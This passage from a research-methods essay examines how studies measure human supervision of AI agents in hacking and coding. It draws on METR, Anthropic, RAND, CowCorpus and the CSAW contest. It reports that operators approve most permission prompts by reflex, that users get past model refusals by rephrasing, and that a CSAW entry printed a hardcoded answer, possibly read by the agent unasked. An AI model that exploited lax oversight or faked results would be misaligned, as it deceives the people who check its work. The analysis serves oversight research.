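METR planned to compare one in ten submissions with its own hand-checked labels and offered a $250 bonus for accurate timing. The researchers report no agreement figure from these checks. Because the bonus was for timing, it is also unclear how closely anyone checked the choice of category. Two people could agree on when an activity began but disagree about whether it was reading or thinking.

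### What the labels showed

METR analysed only 84 hours of video, from 74 of the 128 recordings. It excluded recordings in which the developer used AI against the rules, recordings that were broken for more than 10% of the time, and recordings whose length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer reported. The analysed video covers about 17% of the hours developers spent on the study's tasks.

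The sample also leans towards short tasks. Labellers started with the shortest videos to finish more of them, and many developers didn't record small changes they made after a colleague's review. The average task took two hours, but the analysed recordings average 68 minutes. The researchers warn that this skew may bias their estimates.

Developers were allowed to use AI in 44 of the 74 recordings. In those, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and about 4% waiting for it. Compared with tasks without AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a somewhat larger share idle.

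Both percentages may be too low for developers who used AI. The developer never prompted a model in about one in six of the 44 recordings. If the averages include those recordings, the figures for the rest would be closer to 11% and 5%.

The extra idle time in the AI recordings may also include some waiting. One developer told the researchers that he spent time on Twitter while the AI was working. That is both waiting and unrelated activity, and the labelling instructions have no rule for which label takes priority. A codebook for hacking sessions should label what the agent is doing separately from what the operator is doing.

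METR also used the recordings to check its other data. It found three cases of forbidden AI use among 54 labelled recordings of tasks without AI. When METR recalculated its main result from the length of the recordings, the slowdown was 25%, compared with 24% from developers' reported times for the same tasks. This is good evidence that self-reported times did not distort the comparison between work with AI and work without it. It is weaker evidence that each reported time was right, because similar errors in both conditions could leave the comparison largely unchanged.

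### How to calculate a time share

A time share is the time spent on an activity divided by a stated total. In the invented session described earlier, the operator was reading, typing or deciding for 24 of 60 minutes, a share of 40%. The result depends on three choices.

The share depends partly on whether the total includes breaks. If that operator had spent 12 of the 60 minutes away from the computer, the share would be 40% of the whole session but 50% of the time at the desk (24 of 48 minutes). Either figure is reasonable if the researcher states whether it includes breaks.

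Researchers also have to choose between averaging the percentages from each session, which describes a typical session, and adding up the minutes, which describes how the operator spent their time overall. If an operator waits for 10 minutes of a 20-minute session and 9 minutes of a 180-minute session, the percentages are 50% and 5%, and their average is 27.5%. Adding up the minutes gives 19 of 200, or 9.5%. METR reports average minutes as well as average percentages, which helps readers see whether short recordings have a large effect on a result.

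Timing resolution matters most for very short acts. If each of the 12 permission decisions in the invented session took two seconds, together they would take 24 seconds, or 0.7% of the hour. A labeller who rounded each decision up to 10 seconds would get 3.3%, and one who counted them as part of the surrounding activity would get zero. Counting approvals as events in the permission log is better than timing them from video.

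### When one person runs several agents

Time shares are much harder to interpret when sessions overlap. METR had this problem in its next trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) reports that some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they often worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. METR considers the reported times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

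A bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. The ten developers who returned from the first trial now appeared to take 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. METR calls the data only very weak evidence of how much AI speeds developers up.

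The timing problem comes from the original trial's instruction that developers report only "active time" on each task. This works well when someone stops for the night or waits three days for a colleague's review, but it is less clear what to report when an agent runs for 15 minutes and the developer glances at it twice.

In an invented example, an operator in an isolated lab has agent A examine a practice web server and agent B examine a practice file server.

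| Minutes | Operator | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Writes A's instruction | Not started | Not started |
| 2–6 | Follows A's steps live | Running | Not started |
| 6–10 | Does unrelated work | Running | Not started |
| 10–14 | Writes B's instruction | Running | Not started |
| 14–26 | Does unrelated work | Running | Running |
| 26–30 | Reads A's report | Waiting | Running |
| 30–32 | Replies to A | Waiting | Waiting |
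| 32–37 | Reads B's report and replies | Running | Waiting |
| 37–44 | Does unrelated work | Running | Running |
| 44–50 | Does unrelated work | Finished | Running |
| 50–53 | Follows B's steps live | Finished | Running |
| 53–60 | Does unrelated work | Finished | Running |

Session A lasts from minute 0 to minute 44, and session B from minute 10, when the operator starts writing its instruction, to minute 60. The same hour gives five different totals:

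| Measure | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Start of the first session to the end of the last | 60 |
| Session time | 44 for A + 50 for B | 94 |
| Agent running time | 36 for A + 39 for B | 75 |
| Time with at least one agent running | 75 − 19 minutes when both were running | 56 |
| Operator's active time | 12 on A + 12 on B | 24 |

The operator was active for 24 minutes, which is 40% of the elapsed time (60 minutes) but 26% of the combined session time (94 minutes). The second figure is lower because the combined time counts the overlapping minutes twice. Analysing the two sessions separately and adding up the results produces this error, which is hard to notice because each session looks normal by itself.

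Running a second agent also makes the operator look busier, even though neither agent receives more attention. The operator was active on A for 12 of its 44 minutes (27%) and on B for 12 of its 50 (24%), but was active for 40% of the whole hour, because work on one agent filled some of the time spent waiting for the other.

Active time also differs from live supervision. The operator watched an agent live for 7 of the 75 minutes of running time, or about 9%, and spent the other 17 active minutes writing instructions, reading reports and replying. The 9% figure is probably the most useful of these for studying whether operators catch mistakes as they happen, although an operator who reads reports carefully may still catch many afterwards.

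METR's filter for its labelled recordings would also cause trouble here by removing the session. The video lasts 60 minutes, but an honest operator would report 24 minutes of active time, a difference well over the filter's 20% limit. The filter was a sensible way to catch errors when people did one task at a time, but for operators with several agents it would remove many of the sessions that researchers most want to study.

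### Estimating active time from messages

Most studies won't have video, so they need to estimate the operator's time from the agent log. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives a simple method, which it applies to 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff in January 2026. It divides the day into 10-minute windows and counts a window as active if the person typed at least one message in it. Each window counts only once, even if the person typed in several sessions during it.

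In the invented example, the operator sends messages at minutes 2, 14, 32 and 37. These fall in three 10-minute windows, so the method gives 30 minutes of active time, reasonably close to the 24 minutes on the video. The method counts a full 10 minutes for a single message, but this is partly offset because it omits the time the operator spent reading A's report before minute 30 and watching B at minute 50.

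METR splits the time in each window equally among the sessions in which the person was active. Agents A and B share the window from minute 30 to minute 40, so each gets five minutes from it and 15 minutes in total. The equal split is only a convenience, and the person may actually have spent nine minutes on one agent and one minute on the other.

The method can give odd results at the extremes. The busiest of the seven staff members averaged 11.3 hours of Claude Code use a day over 26 active days. That is about 68 windows a day, which 68 short, evenly spaced messages would be enough to fill. This person often had more than ten terminal sessions open and sometimes left agents running for over an hour, so the figure may reflect how regularly they checked in more than how long they worked.

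Splitting windows between sessions can also inflate a measure of time saved. In one of this person's sessions, two messages led to work that METR's AI judge estimated would take an engineer 785 minutes without AI. METR reports a time savings factor of 196 for this session, so it credited the person with about four minutes. Under the splitting rule, the two messages must have fallen in different windows that the session shared with several others. If the person had spent both full windows on this session, the same work would have given a factor of about 39.

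METR also measures concurrency, the average number of agents running while at least one is active. In the invented example, it is 75 divided by 56, or about 1.3. The busiest staff member averaged 2.3 main agents, or 2.7 including the helper agents they started. Researchers should report whether their count includes helper agents. The Stanford team's agent ran up to eight helpers at once, so a single session can accumulate several hours of agent running time in one hour.

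The method also attributes a model's messages to a person if they look like the person's own, which METR notes can happen when an agent starts new sessions. A check of 100 randomly chosen messages from the busiest user found no obvious errors. That is reassuring for this group, but the check would need to be repeated for operators who automate more.

### Operators' notes as data

Researchers recorded hackers' notes and screens long before AI agents became common. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with over 130 professional hackers, some of whom faced decoy computers. The team recorded keystrokes, screen video, network traffic and command histories on synchronised clocks, and encouraged participants to keep a running log in a chat program. In later work on such data, Ferguson-Walter and Major automatically extracted text from the screen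 recordings and had two experts review the written material. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) added hourly questionnaires about which techniques participants had intended to use and which they had used. Its second experiment removed the psychological traps of the first and added hourly questions about reasoning and mood, so it would be hard to tell how much of any change in behaviour came from the questions.

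The same doubt applies to any study that asks people to write down their reasons. An operator who has to explain why they are pursuing a target may notice that the reason is weak and choose another target. Writing also takes time, and people may prefer actions that are easy to explain. But professional testers already take notes for their reports, so an occasional short message may change little.

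Neither the Stanford team nor METR measured this effect. METR did ask developers in interviews how recording and time tracking had affected them, and they broadly reported no significant effect. This is somewhat reassuring, but self-reports can be inaccurate. In a later survey report, METR (2026) notes that participants in the 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

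In METR's trial, developers recorded their work both with and without AI, so any effect of being recorded would largely cancel out if it was similar in both conditions. It would not cancel out in a study of the human share. If note-taking makes operators intervene more often, the measured share goes up, and researchers can't tell from the data that note-taking was the cause. A better design would ask operators for reasons in a random half of sessions and compare the number of interventions in the two halves. Researchers could also ask for reasons afterwards, while the operator watches the recording, although hindsight might make the decisions sound more deliberate than they were.

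A note written before an action is fairly good evidence of what the person intended, but one written after a success may describe a neat plan that didn't exist at the time. The Stanford instructions asked for both kinds, so an analyst would need to compare each note's timestamp with the nearby commands before treating the note as the reason for an action.

### The privacy cost of recording screens

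A screen recording can capture private messages, passwords and anything else the person opens. Lin and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and consent from the participants. They stored the recordings on encrypted servers with restricted access and promised to delete them after a set period. METR told developers that it would not share their videos outside the organisation, but that staff might watch them or analyse them with private AI models.

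These measures protect participants better than they protect other people. One weakness the professionals found in the university network exposed the home addresses of students and staff, and another exposed records on 27,000 users. If such data appeared on a participant's screen, the recording would have kept a copy, though the people concerned had not agreed to be in a study. This problem is hard to avoid in tests of real networks but mostly disappears in an isolated lab with invented data, which is a good reason to do detailed video studies there.

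Removing names may not be enough to hide participants' identities in a small professional group. The Stanford appendix lists each participant's certifications and describes their work or discoveries, and a colleague might recognise someone from these details together. Becker and colleagues rounded the figures for individual developers and hid the names of projects whose developers had not agreed to share them. Employers are a particular concern because a recording can make a worker look slow or careless. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues promised not to give participants' results to their employers.

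Deleting the video also prevents anyone from checking the labels or applying a new codebook later. A reasonable compromise is to have a second person label a sample before the deletion date and to keep the event table with private text removed. Researchers who need only the timing of approvals and messages can avoid recording video.

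## Claude Code and web agents: counting approvals, interruptions and takeovers

The Stanford and METR studies recorded people's manual work and time, but not how closely they supervised an agent. The most direct measurements of supervision come from people using software and web agents for ordinary work, such as writing code or searching for flights. These measurements are relevant because people also use the same coding agents, including Claude Code, for hacking. But mistakes in a software project are often easy to test for and undo, so people may supervise an agent differently when it is working on someone else's network.

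### How Anthropic counts approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. The figures on experience cover interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and measure experience by the number of sessions a person has had.

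A session has full automatic approval if the agent runs without any manual approval. If a rule covers most commands but the user still approves a few by hand, the session presumably doesn't count as fully automatic. An interruption happens when the user stops the agent while it is working. The study reports interruptions as a share of turns.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
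| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised instead that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubles, but about 91% of experienced users' turns still run uninterrupted.

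Users interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the sessions to check Claude's labels.

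The agent also stops to ask questions. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. An operator who answers "the second option" has directed the session without noticing any problem. A codebook should therefore record who started each exchange, because otherwise an agent that asks more questions will make its operator look more active.

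### Other explanations for the pattern

The experienced users may differ from most new users in more than experience. To reach 750 sessions between September 19 and the study's publication in February, someone needed about five sessions a day, and people that keen may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Suppose a quarter of new users are enthusiasts who use automatic approval in 44% of their sessions, and the rest use it in 12%, for an average of 20%. If only the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the average at that point is 44%, even though nobody has changed their habits.

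There is some evidence that the mix of people matters. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities. These are self-reports, and most of the variation came from neither source, but a change in who is in the sample could shift the average. Comparing each user's early and later sessions would be a better test, but Anthropic's main text does not report this comparison.

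Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks. It estimates that people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks on its public API, but only 67% on complex tasks, such as finding unknown security flaws. Claude Code users also interrupt more on complex tasks. Harder work could therefore lead to both less approval and more interruption, even if a person supervises in the same way.

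Anthropic's follow-up study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions, in which Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. A novice's prompt set off about 5 actions and an expert's about 12, or 2.4 times as many. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each additional level of expertise was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more, so much of the original gap seems to come from those other factors.

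The follow-up doesn't directly test the earlier finding, because it doesn't measure interruptions, and expertise at a task is different from the number of sessions someone has had. The expertise rating also depends partly on whether the user corrects Claude, so researchers can't use it to test whether experts make more corrections.

Longer turns could also explain a rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9%. If a user is equally likely to interrupt in any minute of work, turns would need to be only about 1.8 times as long. The main text doesn't report turn length by user experience. The rate per turn can also rise while the number of interruptions per session falls. For example, a session of 40 turns at 5% would have two interruptions on average, while a session of 20 longer turns at 9% would have 1.8. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August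 and December 2025.

Claude Code at that time asked for approval of each action by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people eventually changing the setting. Some may also reflect better models, because a person's 750th session happens later than their tenth and often uses a better model.

Interruptions plausibly replace approvals in part, because someone who can refuse an action at a prompt has less need to stop the agent later. But the published rates don't show that interruptions happened in the sessions with automatic approval, or that experience made anyone more watchful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they didn't use more safeguards. The survey didn't measure how often they interrupted agents, so it is only weak evidence against Anthropic's reading.

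### Labelling the step where a person takes over

After an interruption stops the agent, the person may send a new instruction or do the work themselves. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded this difference in a dataset called CowCorpus. They had 20 people complete 20 web tasks each, half of them standard and half chosen by the participant. The agent worked in a browser extension and highlighted each action it proposed. Participants could let it continue, pause it or take control.

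The dataset labels every step as the agent's or the person's. An intervention is an unbroken run of human steps, so a takeover in mid-task begins at the first human step after an agent step. The researchers calculate four measures from these labels. Here they are for an invented ten-step session in which the agent takes steps 1–4, the person takes 5 and 6, the agent takes 7–9 and the person takes 10:

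| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention frequency | 2 interventions / 10 steps | 20% |
| Intervention intensity | 3 human steps / 7 agent steps | 43% |
| Average position of human steps | Average of 5/10, 6/10 and 10/10 | 0.7 |
| Handback rate | 1 intervention followed by an agent step / 2 interventions | 50% |

A clustering algorithm used these measures to sort the participants into four groups. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened. "Collaborative" users intervened selectively and gave control back, while "hands-on" users intervened often and alternated with the agent. "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves. The groups averaged five people each, so they are useful descriptions but not well-established types.

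Participants took over to fix errors, enforce preferences they hadn't fully stated, and handle pages the agent couldn't operate. Someone who solves a captcha for the agent gets the same label as someone who stops it from buying the wrong product. Hacking studies would need to code the reason for each takeover separately, since an operator may type a command because the agent is wrong or only because it can't use a graphical program.

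The label also marks when the person acted, which may be well after the agent went wrong. If the agent chooses the wrong filter at step 3 and the person takes over at step 6, the label falls on step 6. Separate labels for the mistake, the pause and the first human step would be more informative.

The handback rate can be misleading when a person takes the last step of a task. In the invented session, step 10 counts as a failure to return control, but the person may only have clicked a final "submit" button, leaving the agent nothing to do. The dataset may also leave out some of the messier sessions, because participants could attempt each task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit.

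The published totals are inconsistent too. The paper gives 1,476 human steps and 2,748 agent steps, a human share of 35%. Its averages per task imply about 500 human steps and 2,640 agent steps, a human share of 16%. The agent totals are close, but one human total is almost three times the other. Perhaps the larger figure includes pauses and resumptions, though the paper doesn't explain the difference.

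Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict interventions from the screen and the session's history. Their best model was right on 85.3% of steps, but so was a rule that always predicted no intervention, because interventions are uncommon. The model identified only 22% of the steps where people intervened. The training data was small, but the result also suggests that people's reasons for taking over are often hard to see in the trace.

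Intervention intensity would miss much of a hacking operator's work because it counts only steps the person performs. In the invented lab session from earlier, it would be 6 manual commands divided by 94 agent commands, or about 6%, which leaves out the three redirections and the correction.

### What an approval can mean

When a log records an action as approved, the operator may have checked it, approved it by reflex, or never been asked because a standing rule allowed it or prompts were disabled. Someone judged the action only in the first case.

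According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and the company thinks some of these approvals are reflexive. The percentage alone can't establish this, because a careful user would also approve 97% of the proposed commands if 97% of them were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but plans also give them more to disagree with.

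Anthropic's controlled experiment is much stronger evidence because the right answer, refusal, was known. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

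The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than a professional on a client's network. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with an automated check. But even if professionals refused four times as often as the testers, they would still approve almost half of the dangerous commands.

Self-reports are more favourable but still mixed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had approved an action, but the agent did something different from what they expected, so even a considered approval may not mean that the operator agreed to what the agent did.

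Careful review of an agent's results is not good evidence that a developer approves its actions carefully either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Refusals can also be misleading, because a person may refuse an action they agree with. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it by hand. A log would show this as a refusal followed by a manual command.

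### How one rule removes dozens of approvals

Standing approval rules are common. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had created a rule to pre-approve shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. One criminal's settings file held 121 pre-approved command patterns.

In another invented lab session, an agent proposes 60 commands, of which 40 only list files. The operator considers listing files harmless and objects to two of the other commands. The log depends heavily on the settings:

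| Setting | Manual approvals | Refusals | Share of prompts refused | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every command | 58 | 2 | 3% | 0 |
| Pre-approve file listing at the first prompt | 19 | 2 | 10% | 0 |
| Disable all prompts | 0 | 0 | No prompts | 2 |

The operator makes the same judgements in all three versions. One rule removes 39 approvals and roughly triples the refusal rate. With prompts disabled, the operator can stop the two unwanted commands only by watching live and interrupting. Approvals fall and interruptions rise, as in Anthropic's data, although the operator is no more trusting or alert than before.

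Rules also vary in how much they allow. One may only let the agent list files, while another may let it run any Python program, and so do almost anything. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow every shell command and another 43% have rules nearly as broad, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Counting the commands each rule covered is therefore more useful than counting rules.

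If the operator wrote a rule last month, today's session may contain no human approval at all. Researchers should record the rule as one earlier decision, not as dozens of new ones. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may come from fatigue.

Another option is to count decisions instead of permissions. In its follow-up study, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of execution decisions (how to do it). In principle, a change in permission settings wouldn't affect these shares, but they depend on how well the model reads the transcript and which decisions it counts as meaningful.

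### What a permission log needs to hold

To separate the possible meanings of an approval, a log needs more than the answer and its source:

| What happened | What the log should hold |
|---|---|
| Checked decision | The full text shown, how long it was on screen with the window in front, and any edit or question before approval |
| Reflex | The same details, plus how many prompts came shortly before |
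| Standing rule | The exact rule matched, who created it and when |
| Disabled prompt | The permission mode at that moment and who chose it |

Claude Code can already supply part of this through its tracing feature, which times the wait for a permission decision separately from the action itself. Tracing is off by default, and even when it is on, the trace omits the user's prompts and the details of the agent's actions unless someone enables them. A researcher might therefore learn that an approval took 14 seconds but not what the operator approved. The wait can also include time the operator spent away from the desk, so the log should show whether the window was in front.

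An edit before approval is the best evidence in the table that the operator read the command. For example, an operator who narrows a command from a whole folder to one file has almost certainly read it. An approval without an edit shows very little about whether the operator read the command, since most acceptable commands need no changes.

Researchers usually need to arrange this logging before a session starts, because only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited agent actions. Even with a complete log, researchers can't always tell a reflexive approval from a quick check, as with the 14-second approvals in the campus contest.

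In an isolated lab, researchers could plant an obviously wrong approval prompt, as Anthropic did, and see whether the operator refuses it. One planted prompt is weak evidence about a single operator, but results from many sessions would show how often operators really check what they approve. Each operator should probably get only one, since anyone who catches it is likely to read later prompts more carefully.

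## The RAND trial and the CSAW competition: collecting traces from many participants

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* covers 41 people, and the Stanford team recorded ten. Two larger projects had 157 and 299 participants. The research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial in which it decided who could use AI and measured the results itself. In an international contest at an event called CSAW, teams had to submit their own records of how they and their AI worked.

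### What RAND measured

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND's trial. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and gave half of the participants access to AI (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Participants worked on three series of linked challenges, and each series represented a complete attack.

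AI access made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a whole series. Novices seemed to gain most on the first questions. RAND thinks the AI gave them some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue.

These results require a record of each participant's answer to each question and how long it took. Such a record shows where people stopped but can't separate skill from motivation, because a novice who learned something and one who only felt encouraged may both answer the next question. Their conversations with the AI might show the difference, but RAND's summary of the trial doesn't describe any coding of those conversations.

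The summary reports one finding about the interaction itself. The model refused a query from half of the participants with AI access (about 39 people), and 40% of those participants (about 16) needed three or more follow-ups. That is roughly one in five of everyone with AI access. The summary does not identify the source of these figures, which could be chat logs, a questionnaire or observers' notes. Chat logs would show every refusal, including any that participants would forget when answering a questionnaire.

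### Coding refusals and follow-ups

The share of participants who met a refusal is hard to compare between studies, because people who send more messages have more chances to meet one. If a model refuses 2% of messages at random, someone who sends 10 messages has an 18% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.98^10), and someone who sends 100 has an 87% chance. If everyone sent 34 messages, about half, as in RAND's trial, would meet a refusal. About half would also meet one if everyone sent 5 messages and the model refused 13% of them. Researchers need the refusal rate per message to distinguish these cases.

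The follow-up figure is ambiguous too. It could mean three attempts after one refusal, or one attempt after each of three refusals. "Needed" also suggests that the participant eventually got an answer, so someone who gave up after two attempts might not count, even though the refusal hindered them more.

A codebook could avoid these problems by labelling the model's response separately from what the participant does next:

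| Label | What the coder has to see |
|---|---|
| Full refusal | The model declines and gives no usable help |
| Partial refusal | The model helps with only part of the request or gives only general advice |
| Rephrasing | The participant asks for the same thing in other words |
| Added context | The participant explains the purpose of the request or who gave permission |
| Narrower request | The participant asks for only part of the original |
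| Change of tool | The participant tries another model or does the step by hand |
| Abandonment | The participant stops working on that step |

For example, suppose a participant in an isolated lab asks about a practice server and the model refuses. The participant rephrases the question and is refused again, then explains that the server belongs to the lab and gets general advice. The participant then asks about the first step only and gets a full answer. A coder would record two full refusals, one partial refusal and three follow-ups, while a count of participants who met a refusal would go up by one. The coder should also record the time between the first refusal and the usable answer, because RAND is concerned that follow-ups made participants less efficient.

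Refusals can also distort measures of human contribution. This participant sent four messages to get one answer, and only the last might count as a redirection. If a study measures contribution by counting messages, a model that refuses more often will make its users look more involved. RAND's trial used five models from three companies, but the summary gives one refusal figure for all of them.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that researchers standardise benchmarks for uplift in hacking and develop tools to collect and analyse the data. Shared labels for refusals would be a modest place to start, and would also help when studies can't be published in full. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts with experience of running uplift studies. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies covered, for commercial or security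 reasons. Published studies also often leave out details of the method. A team that can't release its transcripts could still release counts of refusals and follow-ups, which would be useful if other researchers knew exactly what the team had counted.

Transcripts are also worth keeping, even if nobody codes them at first. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reexamined participants' conversations from a 2025 biology trial and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. This suggested that more than a lack of hands-on knowledge was holding the novices back, which success rates alone could not have shown.

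### What RAND's follow-up shows about operators

Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, which solved them all for less than $20 in model charges. RAND's researchers directed the agent themselves, using simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

This is good evidence that the agent needed little technical direction, but weaker evidence for RAND's conclusion that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same, because no novices took part. The researchers already knew the challenges and could probably tell a stuck process from a slow one. How much this knowledge mattered depends on how they intervened. A novice could easily press a key to stop a command, but might not know which of several programs to end. The published summary gives no count or description of the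 interventions. There were apparently few, so the researchers could have listed each one with its time, what they saw on the screen and what they did.

The follow-up also can't show how much the participants in the original trial had limited the AI's performance. Those participants used 2025 models as chatbots. The follow-up used newer models that could run commands directly, and it replaced the participants with researchers. Any of these changes could have improved the results. A better test of operators would give novices the same agent the researchers used and record their sessions.

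The researchers also observed one model building on progress another model had made on the same target. A trace of the later session alone would make the later model look more capable than it was. To credit a result to an operator or an agent, researchers need to reset the target before each session or record its starting state.

### How CSAW checked who did the work

CSAW (Cyber Security Awareness Week) is a student-run event with a contest in which teams use AI to solve CTF challenges. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers required traces for scoring. The 2025 contest had a class for beginners, a standard track and an expert track.

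On the standard track, the organisers distributed the secret strings along with the challenges so that answers could be verified. A correct string therefore proved very little, and the organisers relied on the record of how the team had found it. What a team had to submit depended on how it had worked:

| Category | What people could do | What the team had to submit |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Talk to the model, make decisions with it and run tools | Complete conversation logs, intermediate outputs, proof of the result and a short report |
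| Autonomous | Build the agent beforehand, then start, stop or watch it | Unaltered logs of the agent's reasoning, actions and results, with all code and data |
| Hybrid | Step in during the agent's run | Both kinds of log and the code, with clear handovers |

Teams could choose a different category for each challenge. Organisers read the logs to check that they were complete and that the string followed from the recorded steps. Xi and colleagues promise three measures of evidence quality but describe only these two. They don't describe rerunning any agents or testing whether two judges would reach the same verdict.

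The organisers rejected eight submissions in 2024 and 2025. In one of the two patterns the study describes, a script carried out several genuine steps of a solution but then printed a hardcoded secret string. The team may have copied the answer or found it in an earlier session that it didn't submit, or the agent may have read it from the challenge files without being asked to. Most of the beginners' teams built safeguards into their agents, and some of these safeguards stopped the agent from reading the answer directly.

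In the other pattern, a person told a supposedly autonomous agent which weaknesses to exploit and how. The organisers excluded these runs because they could no longer tell which steps the agent would have found by itself. That is fair in a contest, but a researcher studying interventions would want these sessions, and would do better to reclassify them as hybrid and label the hint as a redirection.

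The rule also depends heavily on timing. An entry is invalid if a person types a hint during the run, but people could write general security knowledge into the agent's instructions beforehand. One expert team gave its agent a checklist based on how experienced contestants solve each type of challenge. The log could then show no human involvement during the run, even though much of the strategy came from a person. As with standing approval rules, researchers should record these instructions as earlier human decisions, which they can do because CSAW requires teams to submit their code.

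### Missing and selectively submitted traces

Of the 75 teams that registered for the standard track, 38 took part, and 22 of those made a valid submission. The other 16 may have solved nothing, submitted an incomplete record, or only posted a message in the contest's chat server, which counted as taking part. All 18 teams in the beginners' class made valid submissions. They had instructors, five weeks and easier challenges, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from help with preparing submissions.

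A valid submission had to include at least one solved challenge, so the comparison between categories covers only teams that had some success. This is a serious problem for linking interventions to success. Suppose every participating team had redirected its agent at least once. Redirection would then appear in all 22 successful teams and could be mistaken for a cause of their success, even though the other 16 teams had also done it.

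Among the 22 teams, hybrid entries did best and human-in-the-loop entries worst. But there were only three hybrid teams and two autonomous ones, and Xi and colleagues warn that more experienced teams may have chosen to automate more.

The number of human-in-the-loop teams also seems to change between analyses. The study reports 17 teams and an average of 2.7 solved challenges per team, but its results for each challenge add up to 54 solves by these teams. That would average 3.2 for 17 teams, or 2.7 for 20. The percentages of teams that used each AI tool fit 19 teams, since 57.9% is 11 out of 19 and no whole number out of 17 gives that figure. Perhaps some teams' records went into one analysis but not another.

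Even successful teams may have submitted only their best work. The rules called for complete logs, but organisers could not see conversations that a team left out. A team could spend three hours on wrong approaches, work out the answer, then ask a fresh chat the right question and submit only those two messages. The organisers would see a clear path from prompt to result and have no reason to reject the log.

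### How CSAW labelled 48 conversations

Xi and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.2 to label 48 human-in-the-loop conversations from the standard track. One set of labels described how much control the person kept. The model labelled 29 conversations "AI-dependent", 11 "AI-assisted", 7 "collaborative" and 1 "independent".

The AI-dependent conversations averaged only 1.79 rounds, compared with 8.09 for AI-assisted and 10.29 for collaborative ones, so they make up 60% of the conversations but only about a quarter of the rounds. Counting conversations therefore gives quite a different impression of how people worked than counting rounds.

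Xi and colleagues interpret most short conversations as cases where the participant handed over the whole problem and the model solved it. But a short conversation could also be the last of several. Some teams used coding tools such as Cursor, where a single prompt can start a long series of actions, so their entries might involve less human direction than the "human-in-the-loop" category suggests.

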